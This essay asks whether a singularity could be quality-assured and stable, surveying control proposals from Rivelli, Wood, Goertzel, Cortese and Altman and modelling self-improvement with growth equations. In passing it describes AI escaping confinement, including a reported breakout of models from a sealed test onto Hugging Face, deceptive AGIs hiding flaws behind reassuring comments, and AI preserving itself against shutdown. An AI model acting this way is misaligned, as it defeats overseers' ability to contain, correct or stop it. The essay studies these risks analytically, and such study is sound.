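# Can a technological singularity be quality-assured and stable?

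## What would a quality-assured singularity in a stable state be?

A technological singularity is a period in which artificial intelligence (AI) drives progress so fast that people can no longer predict, and perhaps no longer direct, what follows. Most accounts begin with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same. The expected result is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. For decades, mainly mathematicians, futurists and science-fiction writers discussed the subject. In 2026, leaders of several large AI companies began to say that the singularity had started or was about to.

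Could developers manage such a period in steps, with evidence at each step that the next is safe? Would anything about the result become stable, or would the change continue?

### Where the idea comes from

In a 1958 tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about technology's constant acceleration. It seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) quoted the passage in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* and thought that von Neumann had in mind ordinary technical progress rather than superhuman minds.

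The British statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism for the singularity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion", in which capability grows at a rapidly accelerating rate and leaves human intelligence far behind. His argument does not establish how large each improvement would be or how long it would take, and capability would level off if the improvements shrank fast enough.

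Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". A writer for Gizmodo observed that people who quote the passage often drop this condition, along with the paper's opening sentence, in which Good made human survival depend on building such a machine early. Good had already worried about the purposes of such machines in a 1959 lecture that Stafforini quotes, where he wrote that the explosion might bring utopia or extermination, and that the important thing was to give machines the aim of serving human beings. Good (1962) also favored ending up with a single machine under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict.

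In his docility condition, Good expected the machine itself to tell people how to control it, but they could rely on its answer only if they already had reason to trust the machine. That reason would have to come from something other than the answer itself, presumably from how people built the machine.

Vinge gave the idea its modern form in 1993, at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It might come from computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. He used a comparison with evolution to explain why he expected change to be fast. Natural selection tests a design by letting animals live or die, whereas humans can run the test in their heads and so solve many problems thousands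 of times faster. Minds that ran such tests even faster would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals, which Vinge called "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control".

In the same talk, though, Vinge asked whether people could guide events so as to survive. He rejected the obvious methods. A ban would fail because automation gives such a large economic and military advantage that someone else would get it first. Confinement would fail because a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than its jailers would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that also set it free. Built-in rules strict enough to work would leave a machine weaker than its unrestricted rivals. He compared the singularity to an avalanche and argued that because people start it, they can choose some of the initial conditions, even if nobody can be sure which choices are right. He offered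 analogies rather than proofs, but if he was right, most of the work of assurance has to be done early.

### Quality assurance, and why inspection is not enough

The ISO 9000 family of international standards defines quality assurance as the part of quality management that focuses on "providing confidence that quality requirements will be fulfilled", as quoted in *Quality assurance* (2019). Someone has to state the requirements first, and the confidence has to exist before the product goes into use.

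People often use "quality assurance" and "quality control" interchangeably, but quality control in the strict sense means finding defective items and rejecting them, while quality assurance means making items in a way that prevents defects. A sensible maker of aircraft bolts does both. It inspects finished bolts by pulling a sample apart on a rig, and scraps the batch if they break too soon. It also controls the composition of the steel, the temperature of the furnace and the calibration of the tools, and keeps records at every stage, so that it rarely makes bad bolts.

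Inspecting the finished product may work less well for a superintelligence than for a bolt. Inspection is useful only if the inspector can still reject the product, and on Vinge's view of confinement, a finished superintelligence might not stay contained long enough to be rejected. Under recursive self-improvement, each system also helps build the next, so an undetected defect can pass into every later system.

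The phrase "quality-assured singularity" has no agreed definition. It can workably be defined as a transition to superintelligence in which developers take each step only after they have evidence that it meets a stated safety standard.

An obvious candidate for that standard is alignment, the match between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) quotes an interview in which Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, asked, "aligned to whose values?" Different groups of people may disagree on the answer. To make "the system must be aligned" a standard in the engineer's sense, somebody would have to write down whose intentions count and how far a system may depart from them before it fails.

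### Is the phrase a contradiction?

Some definitions rule out a quality-assured singularity. In *What is the technological singularity?*, written for IBM, Mucci (2024) described a scenario in which technological growth becomes "uncontrollable and irreversible". Nobody can assure the quality of a process that is uncontrollable by definition, so no experiment could change the answer under this definition.

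Other definitions are looser. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) described a threshold at which the technology can improve itself, leading to progress that "may prove difficult to fully control". In *Welcome to the singularity*, Kahn (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark spoke of AI speeding up science to a pace that humans will struggle to match. Both describe difficulty rather than impossibility, so they leave open whether a singularity can be quality-assured. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* warns that the competing definitions carry different implications, and the answer to that question depends on which one is used.

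Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for the London think tank Sapience Project, made the disagreement easier to locate. He concluded that all careful accounts share three elements:

- **Acceleration** is a rising rate of growth in some quantity, such as computations per dollar or economic output.
- **Superintelligence** means minds so far beyond ours that measures such as IQ lose their meaning.
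- **Discontinuity** is a break in history. Eden compared it to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer can see nothing.

People who find the phrase contradictory are relying on a strong form of discontinuity. Those who think the question is open keep acceleration and superintelligence but weaken or drop discontinuity. The physicist Eric Chaisson has defended roughly that combination. In Eden's account, he accepts that superintelligence is coming but sees no reason, on a cosmic scale, to rank it above earlier leaps in complexity. The position is therefore at least coherent, though not very comforting, since an event that is unremarkable on that scale can still be disastrous for the people who live through it.

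Discontinuity also combines two claims, that nobody can foresee what happens and that nobody can control it, and the first can be true without the second. The owner of a strong chess program cannot predict its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as the program. The owner can still be certain that every move will be legal, because the surrounding software rejects any other. Quality assurance requires only this kind of confidence about a stated property, not a forecast of everything a system will invent. The comparison is limited, because a chess program acts in a tiny world whose rules it cannot change, while a superintelligence would act in a much larger one. Eden listed "Can AI be controlled?" among the open questions and reported that research up to then had largely found such control difficult if not impossible.

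In some of the accounts Eden surveyed, the transition lasts a few hours; in others, it lasts several decades. Checking takes time because people have to run tests, read the results and sometimes refuse to go on. A transition that lasted only hours would contain no steps they could check. The working definition therefore assumes either that the transition is already slow enough or that somebody can slow it down.

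### What exactly would be stable?

A stable state is a condition that a system returns to after a disturbance, like a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. In a singularity, "stable" could describe the growth of AI capability, the goals that AI systems pass on, or society. Showing that one of these is stable would not show that the others are.

Capability growth is stable if it returns to a level, or to a steady pace, after a sudden advance. Vinge described one version of this as an alternative to a singularity. If nobody could automate the design work behind better hardware, performance would level off, leaving very powerful machines but no runaway growth. He thought people might remember that time as a golden age, and also as the end of progress. Goals are stable if each generation of AI pursues the same goals as its predecessors, and small errors in passing them on die out before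 they add up. Society is stable if its institutions and economy recover from shocks.

Suppose a company's AI systems run a country's ports and design their own successors. After ten generations the systems stop improving, and every generation has moved cargo as the port authority intended. Their capability and goals are therefore stable. But society is not, because the same systems have taken over most of the country's clerical work in two years and the government has fallen as a result.

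In another version of the story, the government copes and the improvements still run out, but each successor gives a little less weight to the authority's instructions than the one before. Nobody notices, because the cargo keeps moving. The goals have failed even though society is calm and the technology has settled. In a further version, the goals hold and the government copes, but the improvements never run out and each generation arrives sooner than the last. The country may look peaceful for years even though nothing is keeping capability stable.

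A stable state can still be a bad one. *AGI and Lock-in* raises the possibility that very stable institutions could be an existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future, if they implemented badly chosen and inflexible values.

### Has a singularity already begun?

If the singularity has already begun, anyone hoping to assure its quality is late. Sam Altman's statements do not settle whether it has. In June 2025 he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In July 2026 he told a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). By December he was saying that "we are on the eve of the singularity" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*). Taken literally, the December statement places the singularity in the future, after he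 had said it was already under way.

Altman makes more sense when read more loosely. Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasted him with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects an unmistakable break. Altman means a change that begins while people are still in control and daily life feels normal, so almost any new capability can count as a sign of it. He does seem to place full recursive self-improvement (RSI) in the future. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he said in December he was not highly confident that pressing "the button on full RSI" would go well for people, and that he called for limits on it. A week earlier, he and OpenAI's Greg Brockman had argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

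Elon Musk also said in January 2026 that the singularity had begun, and Clark told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had started that year. Demis Hassabis, chairman of Google DeepMind, preferred the phrase "in the foothills". The founders of the payments company Stripe dated the start to January 1st, and Kahn reported the figures behind their view. New sign-ups to Stripe rose 50% in a year, and the median new business on the platform earned 50% more than its counterpart had at the same stage a year before. These figures are good evidence of acceleration in one company's data, but they do not show that human affairs have become unpredictable. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers, all the work of one unreleased model, covering more than 370 outstanding problems. Those papers come closer to showing superintelligence, at least in one field.

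The denial came on 31 July, in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). Days before Altman's podcast appearance, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Sydney experts replied that the model involved had not changed or learned anything from what it did. Training fixes a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, and a smarter model requires another training run, which humans start. They also rejected the idea of a single scale of intelligence on which machines could overtake people.

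The point about fixed parameters is correct, but Good's intelligence explosion requires only a machine that can design a better successor, not one that rewrites itself while running. The University of Sydney experts grant that models already generate training data and write code for the systems around them. The remaining human role is to start each run, and that role can shrink gradually. The objection to ranking intelligence on a single scale is sound against anyone who treats intelligence as one number. It is weaker against superintelligence defined as outperforming the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, because people can judge that task by task.

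Brian Jackson, a research director at the advisory firm Info-Tech, gave Quiroz-Gutierrez a simpler reason for doubt. He said a singularity would involve AI setting its own goals and sustaining itself, whereas these models were pursuing a task that humans had given them and OpenAI could still shut them down. Of Eden's three elements, acceleration is well under way, superintelligence is arriving unevenly, and the loss of control required under strict definitions has not happened. As Sanders noted, the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold. This is a practical problem for quality assurance, because nobody can insist on evidence before a threshold is crossed if it hasn't been defined.

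## Who has proposed a controlled singularity, and how would it work?

Nobody has published a plan under the name "quality-assured singularity", but several writers have described ways for people to keep some control over a singularity. They disagree about whether to control the things AI designs, the companies that build AI, the whole world's technology, or the gap between machine and human intelligence.

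### Letting AI write the rules but not apply them

The philosopher Rivelli (2025), in *A Soft Landing into the Singularity*, finds it paradoxical to take critical decisions away from unreliable humans and give them to an unreliable machine. Surgeons, air traffic controllers and nuclear plant operators follow checklists and other fixed procedures because tired or stressed people make mistakes. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are also erratic. They produce text by repeatedly picking the next word or word fragment at random, with likelier ones picked more often, so the same question can get different answers, some of them false. Rivelli calls the likely result of giving critical decisions to such a machine "whimsical" governance.

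Rivelli's alternative, "mediated control", has four parts. The designer is a language model that has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning it can match people across most kinds of thinking. It works as a "meta-programmer", inventing algorithms and general methods for producing more of them. Its unpredictability is useful because it may find something no engineer would have tried. The algorithms themselves must be deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output. People then decide whether to use an algorithm, and in a democracy he would leave that choice to elected bodies or even a referendum. Ordinary computers run the chosen algorithms, or human staff follow them to the letter where full automation isn't feasible, so the AGI never has direct control.

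Rivelli overstates the importance of randomness. Engineers can switch off the random draw in a language model, which makes its answers far more repeatable, but they still can't predict how it will answer a question nobody has tried. A conventional program's real advantage is its explicit rules, which people can read, test piece by piece and sometimes prove things about.

For example, a controller for a regional power grid has to keep supply matched to demand from second to second. European operators know the two match when the current alternates at close to 50 cycles per second (50 hertz). If a large power station fails, this frequency drops. If it drops too far, other stations disconnect to avoid damage, and the blackout spreads.

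Under mediated control, the operator's engineers would first write down what the controller must do. It might have to keep the frequency between 49.8 and 50.2 hertz in normal operation, never load a line beyond its rating and, in a shortage, disconnect customers in a set order with hospitals last. The AGI would then write the program. Rivelli would require separate modules, perhaps one to forecast demand, one to set the output of power stations and one to disconnect customers. Each module would need comments explaining how it works and what it contributes to the whole program.

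Engineers would test every module alone, then the modules together, then the complete system in a simulation with broken lines, false sensor readings and deliberate attacks. They would also try to formally verify the module that disconnects customers, which means proving mathematically that it meets its specification. They would send anything that failed back to the AGI to redo.

If the program passed, the energy regulator would decide whether to install it, perhaps in one district first. The program would run on the control room's computers with the AGI disconnected, while a monitor checked for odd behavior. Rivelli wants the monitor because even simple deterministic rules can produce results that nobody can predict without running them, which he calls weak emergence. For instance, two neighboring grids, each with a correct controller, could still push power back and forth in growing swings.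 The monitor would help only if staff could step in before the swings did damage.

### What the soft landing leaves out

People can verify some properties of an algorithm they don't understand. Nobody could understand all of a controller with ten million lines of code, but a small proof-checking program could confirm a proof that the controller never overloads a power line. People would need to understand only the checker and the statement it confirmed. This works for requirements that somebody can state exactly. If an operator forgot to forbid cutting off power to the same district every evening, the check would not reveal the omission.

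Rivelli expects complete proofs of very complex code to be out of reach in the near term, and would reserve them for the most critical parts. He also concedes that a deterministic program could become too intricate for people to follow, which would bring back the opacity he wanted to avoid. He proposes that the AGI write explanatory comments, and that people who can't follow the code ask the AGI to explain it. These remedies are weak because, like Good's docility condition, they help only people who already have reason to trust the machine. A deceptive AGI could put a reassuring comment beside a flaw.

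Some tasks may not suit fixed rules. For example, nobody can specify exactly what a well-run world economy does, and a rule-based program for it might need more computing power than anyone has. Rivelli accepts that authorities may then reluctantly turn to neural networks, despite their unpredictability. He suggests hybrids in which fixed rules make the safety decisions and AI only processes inputs or adjusts settings within limits. He answers critics who call the result a "poor singularity" by saying that it is a prudent one.

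The larger gap concerns AI that improves AI. Suppose the laboratory that owns the AGI asks it for a better training program. The program is ordinary code that engineers can test, managers can approve and conventional computers can run, so it passes through all four parts of Rivelli's scheme. But it produces a new neural network, and nobody can tell from the training code how that network will behave. Recursive self-improvement could therefore continue even if mediated control were fully enforced on every power grid in the country.

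In Rivelli's proposal, developers would train the AGI mainly on science and engineering, confine it to design work and avoid giving it agency, the capacity to pursue its own aims. He does not explain how they would confirm that each new version still met these limits. The industry was also moving the other way. In June 2025, Altman wrote that agents able to do "real cognitive work" had arrived.

Rivelli admits that no framework can guarantee safety against a sufficiently advanced AGI that sets out to deceive people. He worries that AI used outside the control systems, in media or art, could spread fake news to influence the public decision about which algorithms to adopt. He also leaves open who would write the AGI's instructions, and presents the scheme as a thought experiment or, at most, a very general guideline. The scheme is mainly a plan for keeping society stable while people use powerful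 AI. It offers little on how to keep capability growth stable, or how to keep goals stable as one AI passes them to the next.

### Stopping the production line

The futurist David Wood proposes applying controls to the development of AI itself. *The Singularity Principles* (Wood, 2022) draws on years of discussions he chaired at London Futurists. Its 21 principles come closer than any other proposal to quality assurance as engineers use the term. The book's chapters are on the Transpolitica website.

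Before a project starts, its developers would write down the outcomes they want, separately from the technology they hope to build. Outside reviewers would then question the plan. In Transpolitica's *Analysing goals and potential outcomes*, Wood says these reviewers need not have a veto, though developers must take proper account of their concerns.

Transpolitica's *Solution characteristics* argues that developers should show, before release, both that the specification covers what people need and that the product meets the specification. The forgotten district in the power-grid example is a flaw in the specification, so checking the code would not reveal it. After release, the owner would have to monitor the product in real time and investigate alarms, or face legal penalties.

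Wood also addresses the case that Rivelli does not cover, in which AI systems recommend the next step in developing a technology. Transpolitica's *Responsible development* states that a team of people must review and approve the recommendation. Several independent AIs might examine it first, but people would make the final decision on anything serious.

Wood would tolerate opaque technology for a while, provided that somebody could correct its failures before they became ruinous. Doctors, for example, used aspirin for decades before anyone learned in 1971 how it worked. He would reject an opaque system if its failures could escalate faster than people could fix them. Many neural networks are opaque, so his rule, taken literally, would forbid a self-improving one that people could not reliably stop.

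A good safety record would not be enough to change his mind. In August 2007, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs said the bank was seeing 25-standard-deviation moves several days in a row. If prices had followed a bell curve, even a six-standard-deviation move would have occurred less than once in a million years of daily measurements. The bell curve applies when many independent influences add up, but hidden links between financial institutions meant that the influences on prices were not independent. For the same reason, nine safe generations of AI would be weak evidence that a tenth would be safe if it interacted with the world in a new way.

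Under the proposal, work must halt if developers cannot follow the principles and somebody blocks the remedy. In Transpolitica's *Evolution and enforcement*, Wood compares this rule to Toyota's practice of letting any worker who noticed a serious problem stop the line by pulling a cord. Output fell in the short term, but quality and reliability improved. The comparison makes the proposal look more practical than it is, because a car factory that stops for an hour loses a few sales to its rivals at most, whereas an AI company that stops may believe it is giving its rivals a permanent lead.

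Wood recognizes this difficulty and wants laws, backed by democratic politics, to make everyone stop together. His long list of requirements in Transpolitica's *Key success factors* includes "pervasive surveillance" to detect violations and a network of countries, perhaps beginning with the G7, willing to take resources away from violators anywhere in the world. Much of this would have to exist before the first company could safely stop.

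Wood also writes in Transpolitica's *To AGI or not AGI?* that there is no guarantee the principles would work, because AGI might emerge with harmful values and resist attempts to control it. Transpolitica's *Extended table of contents* includes the heading "The impossibility of full verification", which seems to conflict with a principle that promotes verifiability.

Wood has since moved toward stopping sooner. *The Oligarch Control Problem* (dw2, 2025), a December post on his blog, argues that society must bring AI development under control before it approaches AGI, partly because the few people who own such systems could become as hard to control as the AI. In an August post on the same blog, he had already said that his priority had shifted from governing AGI as it arrived to a global pause on any AI that could lead to self-improving AGI, until the world could justifiably be highly confident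 that the result would be beneficial. In effect, this replaces a series of small checks with one very large one. Wood put the chance of a pause at about two in three, while one online commenter put it at one in a hundred.

In *An audacious singularity analogy*, Wood (2025) hopes that better alternatives will make a pause easier to accept. He compares the problem with clean energy, which people adopt willingly once it costs less than dirty energy. If AI without autonomy could deliver the cures that people want from AGI, developers might switch to it without anyone pleading with them. Rivelli has a similar hope for AI that designs without acting. Wood adds that entrenched interests would resist the switch, and that neither transparency nor a lack of autonomy is a complete solution.

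### Giving the job to an AI

Somebody would have to run the surveillance that Wood's principles require. The AI researcher Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, had already suggested building an AI to do it. He thought that nobody could halt technological progress, that small groups would be able to do increasing damage with it, and that governments were too slow to keep watch. He also thought nobody knew how to make a vastly superhuman AI that would stay friendly as it rewrote itself. In his view, a less powerful AI could keep society stable while people worked on that problem.

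Goertzel's AI nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would control a huge number of robots and have access to worldwide surveillance. Its builders would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals or rapidly raising its intelligence. It would help to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and stop anyone from developing technology that threatened its work. It would also avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance. Within 200 years, a figure Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary, it would hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

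Goertzel's nanny proposal is the one most directly aimed at a stable state. The nanny would hold back capability growth, keep its own goals fixed and protect society from technological shocks. All of this depends on its builders getting it right at the start. Goertzel wants an open, international and democratic project to build the nanny. He thinks people should "get a feel for its realities" before giving it much power, but does not say what evidence would be enough. He replies only "Oops" to the objection that somebody might discover a fatal flaw soon after the nanny took over, when nobody could undo the mistake.

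The nanny's goals could also conflict. For example, a hospital's research AI might be close to both curing dementia and outgrowing the nanny's control. The nanny would have a mandate to stop the research, but a strong majority of people might oppose stopping it. Goertzel's list does not establish which goal takes priority. He also instructs the nanny to stay open to suggestions that it is misinterpreting its goals, but he admits that it could misinterpret this instruction too.

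According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that making a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a fully friendly AI. Goertzel thinks the nanny would be much easier because it never has to preserve its goals through radical self-modification. He is right that this avoids one very hard problem, but its builders would still have to choose goals that stay acceptable when something much smarter than people pursues them with worldwide power. The nanny would also be smarter than humans by close to the margin that Vinge thought would make control hopeless.

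Goertzel and Wood also disagree about whether the nanny would cling to power. Goertzel argues that the usual reasons for expecting AI to seek resources and power apply mainly to systems competing with rough equals, and the nanny would have no such rivals. Wood argued in a December 2025 post on dw2 that an AI with any goal at all has a logical reason to preserve itself. Wood's argument seems stronger here, since the nanny cannot hold back dangerous technology after somebody switches it off.

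If people still had no safe way forward when the nanny's 200 years ended, Goertzel would consider launching it again for another couple of centuries. In a later journal paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, he also considers a version that would prevent the singularity forever. That version would create lock-in, meaning that nobody could change the main features of the world for a very long time.

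### Keeping people level with the machines

Other writers object to any guardian. Cortese (2014), in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, considers it unethical to let one agent decide humanity's fate or to bind a self-modifying AI permanently to human values. He sees the danger in one agent being far more intelligent than the others. If everyone became more intelligent together, nobody would be superintelligent relative to anyone else.

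Cortese proposes dividing the AI's self-improvement into increments. At each increment, the AI would devise a test to compare its intelligence with that of humans, then find a way to raise human intelligence to the same level by changing the nervous system. It would take its next step only after people had caught up. The AI would treat this work as part of its own upgrade.

In a hypothetical case where the AI needs a month to improve itself and people need ten years to develop, test and deliver each treatment, progress slows to about one increment per decade. The human step then acts as a pace limit (a rule that slows AI self-improvement) and leaves plenty of time for checks. But the AI could advance about 120 times faster by skipping the human step, and so could any rival that never adopted the rule.

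Cortese acknowledges that an AI can change itself by rewriting a file, while changing a brain requires physical intervention, and changing it too quickly might destroy the continuity of the person. He proposes gradually replacing the brain's parts with computer simulations until people are software too. This might let people keep up with AI, but it would also remove the slow step that had been limiting the speed of the whole process.

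Cortese presents the plan as a way to avoid having to design an AI whose goals survive repeated self-modification, but it works only if at least one goal does. The AI must continue to treat human improvement as compulsory at every step, even though Cortese wants it to be free to revise its own values. The AI also decides what counts as equality and whether it has been reached. Equality would not guarantee peace, since people of similar intelligence have fought one another throughout history.

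### Expecting a smooth ride

Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* is much more a forecast than a design. He expects progress to follow "one smooth curve", with people quickly coming to treat each new wonder as routine. Researchers already use AI to build better AI, which he calls a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". He suggests that developers first solve alignment well enough to "robustly guarantee" that AI acts on what people collectively want in the long term. They would then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, so that it isn't too concentrated in any person, company or country.

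The order of the steps amounts to a safety rule, but nobody enforces it. Altman does not say who would decide whether developers had solved alignment, what evidence that decision would require, or who would delay the second step if alignment remained unsolved.

The forecast relies partly on progress being smooth. Altman observes that exponential growth always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. This is true however fast the growth is, so it gives no reason to think that people can keep up. If AI capability on some measure doubles every year, the newest systems at the end of a six-month safety review will be about 1.4 times as capable as those at the start. If it doubles every month, they will be 64 times as capable, though the curve is just as smooth. Altman himself raises the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year, or even a month.

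He also relies on people's ability to adapt. They found new work after the industrial revolution, and he expects society to make mistakes with superintelligence and learn from them. That is reasonable for mistakes that people survive. In a 2023 blog post, Wood distinguished between "harm", which people can learn from by trial and error, and global "ruin", which calls for a different approach. Altman does warn in his essay that a small misalignment could do great damage when hundreds of millions of people use the same system.

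Only two of the five proposals, Wood's and Cortese's, include a specific check between one generation of AI and the next, and in Cortese's the AI performs the check.

| Proposal | What is checked | Who checks | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivelli's mediated control | Algorithms for critical systems | Engineers, then elected bodies or voters | The AI that designs the algorithms stays honest and has no aims of its own |
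| Wood's principles | Each project, before and after release | Independent reviewers, human overseers and regulators | Rival companies and countries will all halt when they should |
| Goertzel's AI nanny | Everyone else's dangerous technology | The nanny | Its builders get its goals right the first time |
| Cortese's distributed explosion | Whether people have caught up with the AI | The AI, using its own test | The AI keeps waiting for people |
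| Altman's gentle singularity | Alignment, before wide access | Nobody specified | Developers solve alignment in time |

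## When does self-improvement run away, and when does it settle?

Whether anyone will have time to check each generation of AI depends on how much one improvement speeds up the next. Good argued for an intelligence explosion without giving a figure for this. Later writers turned his argument into equations, which describe a runaway, a steady climb or a plateau depending on a few numbers that nobody has yet measured well.

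### One equation, three kinds of growth

Let A stand for the capability of the best AI systems on some numerical scale. A common model of self-improvement is:

dA/dt = cA^p

The left side is the speed at which capability, A, rises. The constant c sets the overall pace, and the exponent p sets how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. When A doubles, this speed rises by a factor of 2^p, which is about 1.4 if p is 0.5, 2 if p is 1, and about 2.8 if p is 1.5.

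If A starts at 1 and c is 1, the three cases soon separate:

| Time | A when p = 0.5 | A when p = 1 | A when p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 |
| 1.98 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |
| 10 | 36 | about 22,000 | no value |

When p = 1, A grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. When p is below 1, A still grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. When p is above 1, each doubling takes less time, and the doubling times shrink so fast that A passes every finite level before a fixed date. This is called a finite-time singularity.

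To find the date, add up the time that A spends at each level. Climbing a small distance dA takes a time of dA/(cA^p). If p is above 1, the sum of these times from the starting level A(0) to infinity is:

t* = A(0)^(1−p) / (c(p − 1))

With A(0) = 1, c = 1 and p = 1.5, this is 1/0.5 = 2. If p is 1 or less, the sum is infinite, so there is no date.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) isn't sure that anyone in the field expects capability to actually become infinite. A model that predicts infinite capability by some date would stop fitting at some point before then, but it could still fit well for a while, much as an exponential curve describes the start of an epidemic that later runs out of people to infect.

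### What would push the exponent above 1?

Recent models of self-improvement borrow from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed this equation for technological progress in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The number λ is at most 1 and is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The number β is above zero and is higher if good ideas run out quickly. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so there is no explosion.

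The result can change if AI does the research. Suppose A now measures how efficiently AI does a human researcher's work. A company with a fixed amount of computing power, C, can run twice as many AI researchers each time the efficiency of its AI doubles, so its workforce is C times A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives p = 1 + λ − β. Growth therefore runs away if λ is larger than β, which means the extra researchers speed up progress more than the shortage of ideas slows it. If λ is 0.75 and β is 0.25, p is 1.5, as in the example above. If β is 0.9 instead, p is 0.85 and the growth rate keeps falling even though AI does all the research.

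Ord points out that this models a labor explosion, because A measures the cost of doing research and not intelligence. He treats the model as a rough lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter.

### Why the length of a cycle matters

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, but AI systems arrive in generations. Developers have to design, train and test a system before it can help to build the next one. Ord calls the time for one trip around this loop the generation time. He proves that a process of this kind has a singularity if, and only if, it meets both of these conditions:

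- The generation times add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time.
- The gains in A add up to infinity.

To prove this, suppose first that the generation times add up to infinity. Then only finitely many generations fit in before any given date, and finitely many finite gains have a finite sum. If instead the gains have a finite total, A stays below a ceiling even after infinitely many generations. If the generation times have a finite total but the gains add up to infinity, A passes every level before that total time has elapsed.

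In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example that meets both conditions. Computer speeds had been doubling about every two years. Suppose AI systems take over the work of producing the next doubling and run on the computers they improve. After each doubling they work twice as fast, so the next takes half as long. The total is 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4 years, by which time the computers would be infinitely fast.

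Shrinking generation times are not always enough to produce a singularity. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the total time 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, so there is no singularity, however much better each generation is than the last. If the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is finite, at about 101 years. In that case, even gains that shrink as 1/n are enough for a singularity.

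Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to be able to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI may be able to rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but better training methods take months and new chip-making technology can take decades. A mandatory waiting period between generations would set a legal minimum generation time.

If Solomonoff's researchers always needed at least a month to double their computers' speed, there would be no singularity, but growth would still be very fast. Their computers would be 64 times faster after four years, rather than infinitely faster, and about 260,000 times faster after five.

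For this reason, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to have several phases. Growth would accelerate as AI took over research and shortened the cycle. Once the cycle could get no shorter, growth would continue at a fast but steady exponential rate. It would then flatten as AI approached some ceiling, which might come from the available training data, silicon chips or neural networks themselves. Capability would stabilize only in this last phase, and nobody knows how far above human ability it would level off.

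### A stable level with a tipping point

Growth can also settle at one level and still run away after a large enough push. Ishizaki and Sugiyama, in *Large Language Models*, consider language models that write the code to train their own successors. Once a model can write code complex enough for the whole training process, it can have "offspring", and the population may grow like a population of animals. One of their equations for the number of systems, N, is:

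dN/dt = N(aN² − (k/L)N + r)

Here r is the growth rate when there are few systems and plenty of resources. The term (k/L)N represents crowding, where L is the number of systems the available resources can support. The term aN² represents what a larger population gains by acquiring more resources and using them better. If a is zero and r equals k, the population settles at L.

Setting k, L and r to 1 leaves aN² − N + 1 inside the brackets. The population stops growing where this expression equals zero, at N = (1 ± √(1 − 4a)) / (2a). If a is above 0.25, 1 − 4a is negative, so no real N satisfies this and growth never stops. Ishizaki and Sugiyama give the general threshold as a > k/(4L²), which is correct when r equals k.

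At a = 0.2 there are two such levels, near 1.38 and 3.62. A population below 1.38 grows and one between the two levels shrinks, so 1.38 is a stable state. Above 3.62 the population keeps growing, so 3.62 is a tipping point. If one unit is a million systems and 2 million were suddenly added to a population of 1.38 million, it would shrink back to 1.38 million. Adding 2.3 million would take it past the tipping point. The aN² term would then soon dominate, growth would behave as if p were 3, and the population in the model would reach infinity in finite time.

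In the model, a runaway can also look like a plateau. At a = 0.26 there is no stable level, but the population's growth rate falls from close to 100% per unit of time when it is small to about 4% near 1.9 million. Growth then speeds up again and never stops. Someone who measured the population near 1.9 million might reasonably but wrongly report that it was settling down.

All of this concerns the number of AI systems, not their intelligence. A million copies of a mediocre model are not a superintelligence, though they could still do a lot of harm. Ishizaki and Sugiyama chose the aN² term as an illustration and did not estimate a from data, so their model cannot be used to determine which side of the threshold the world is on.

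### Could operators measure the danger?

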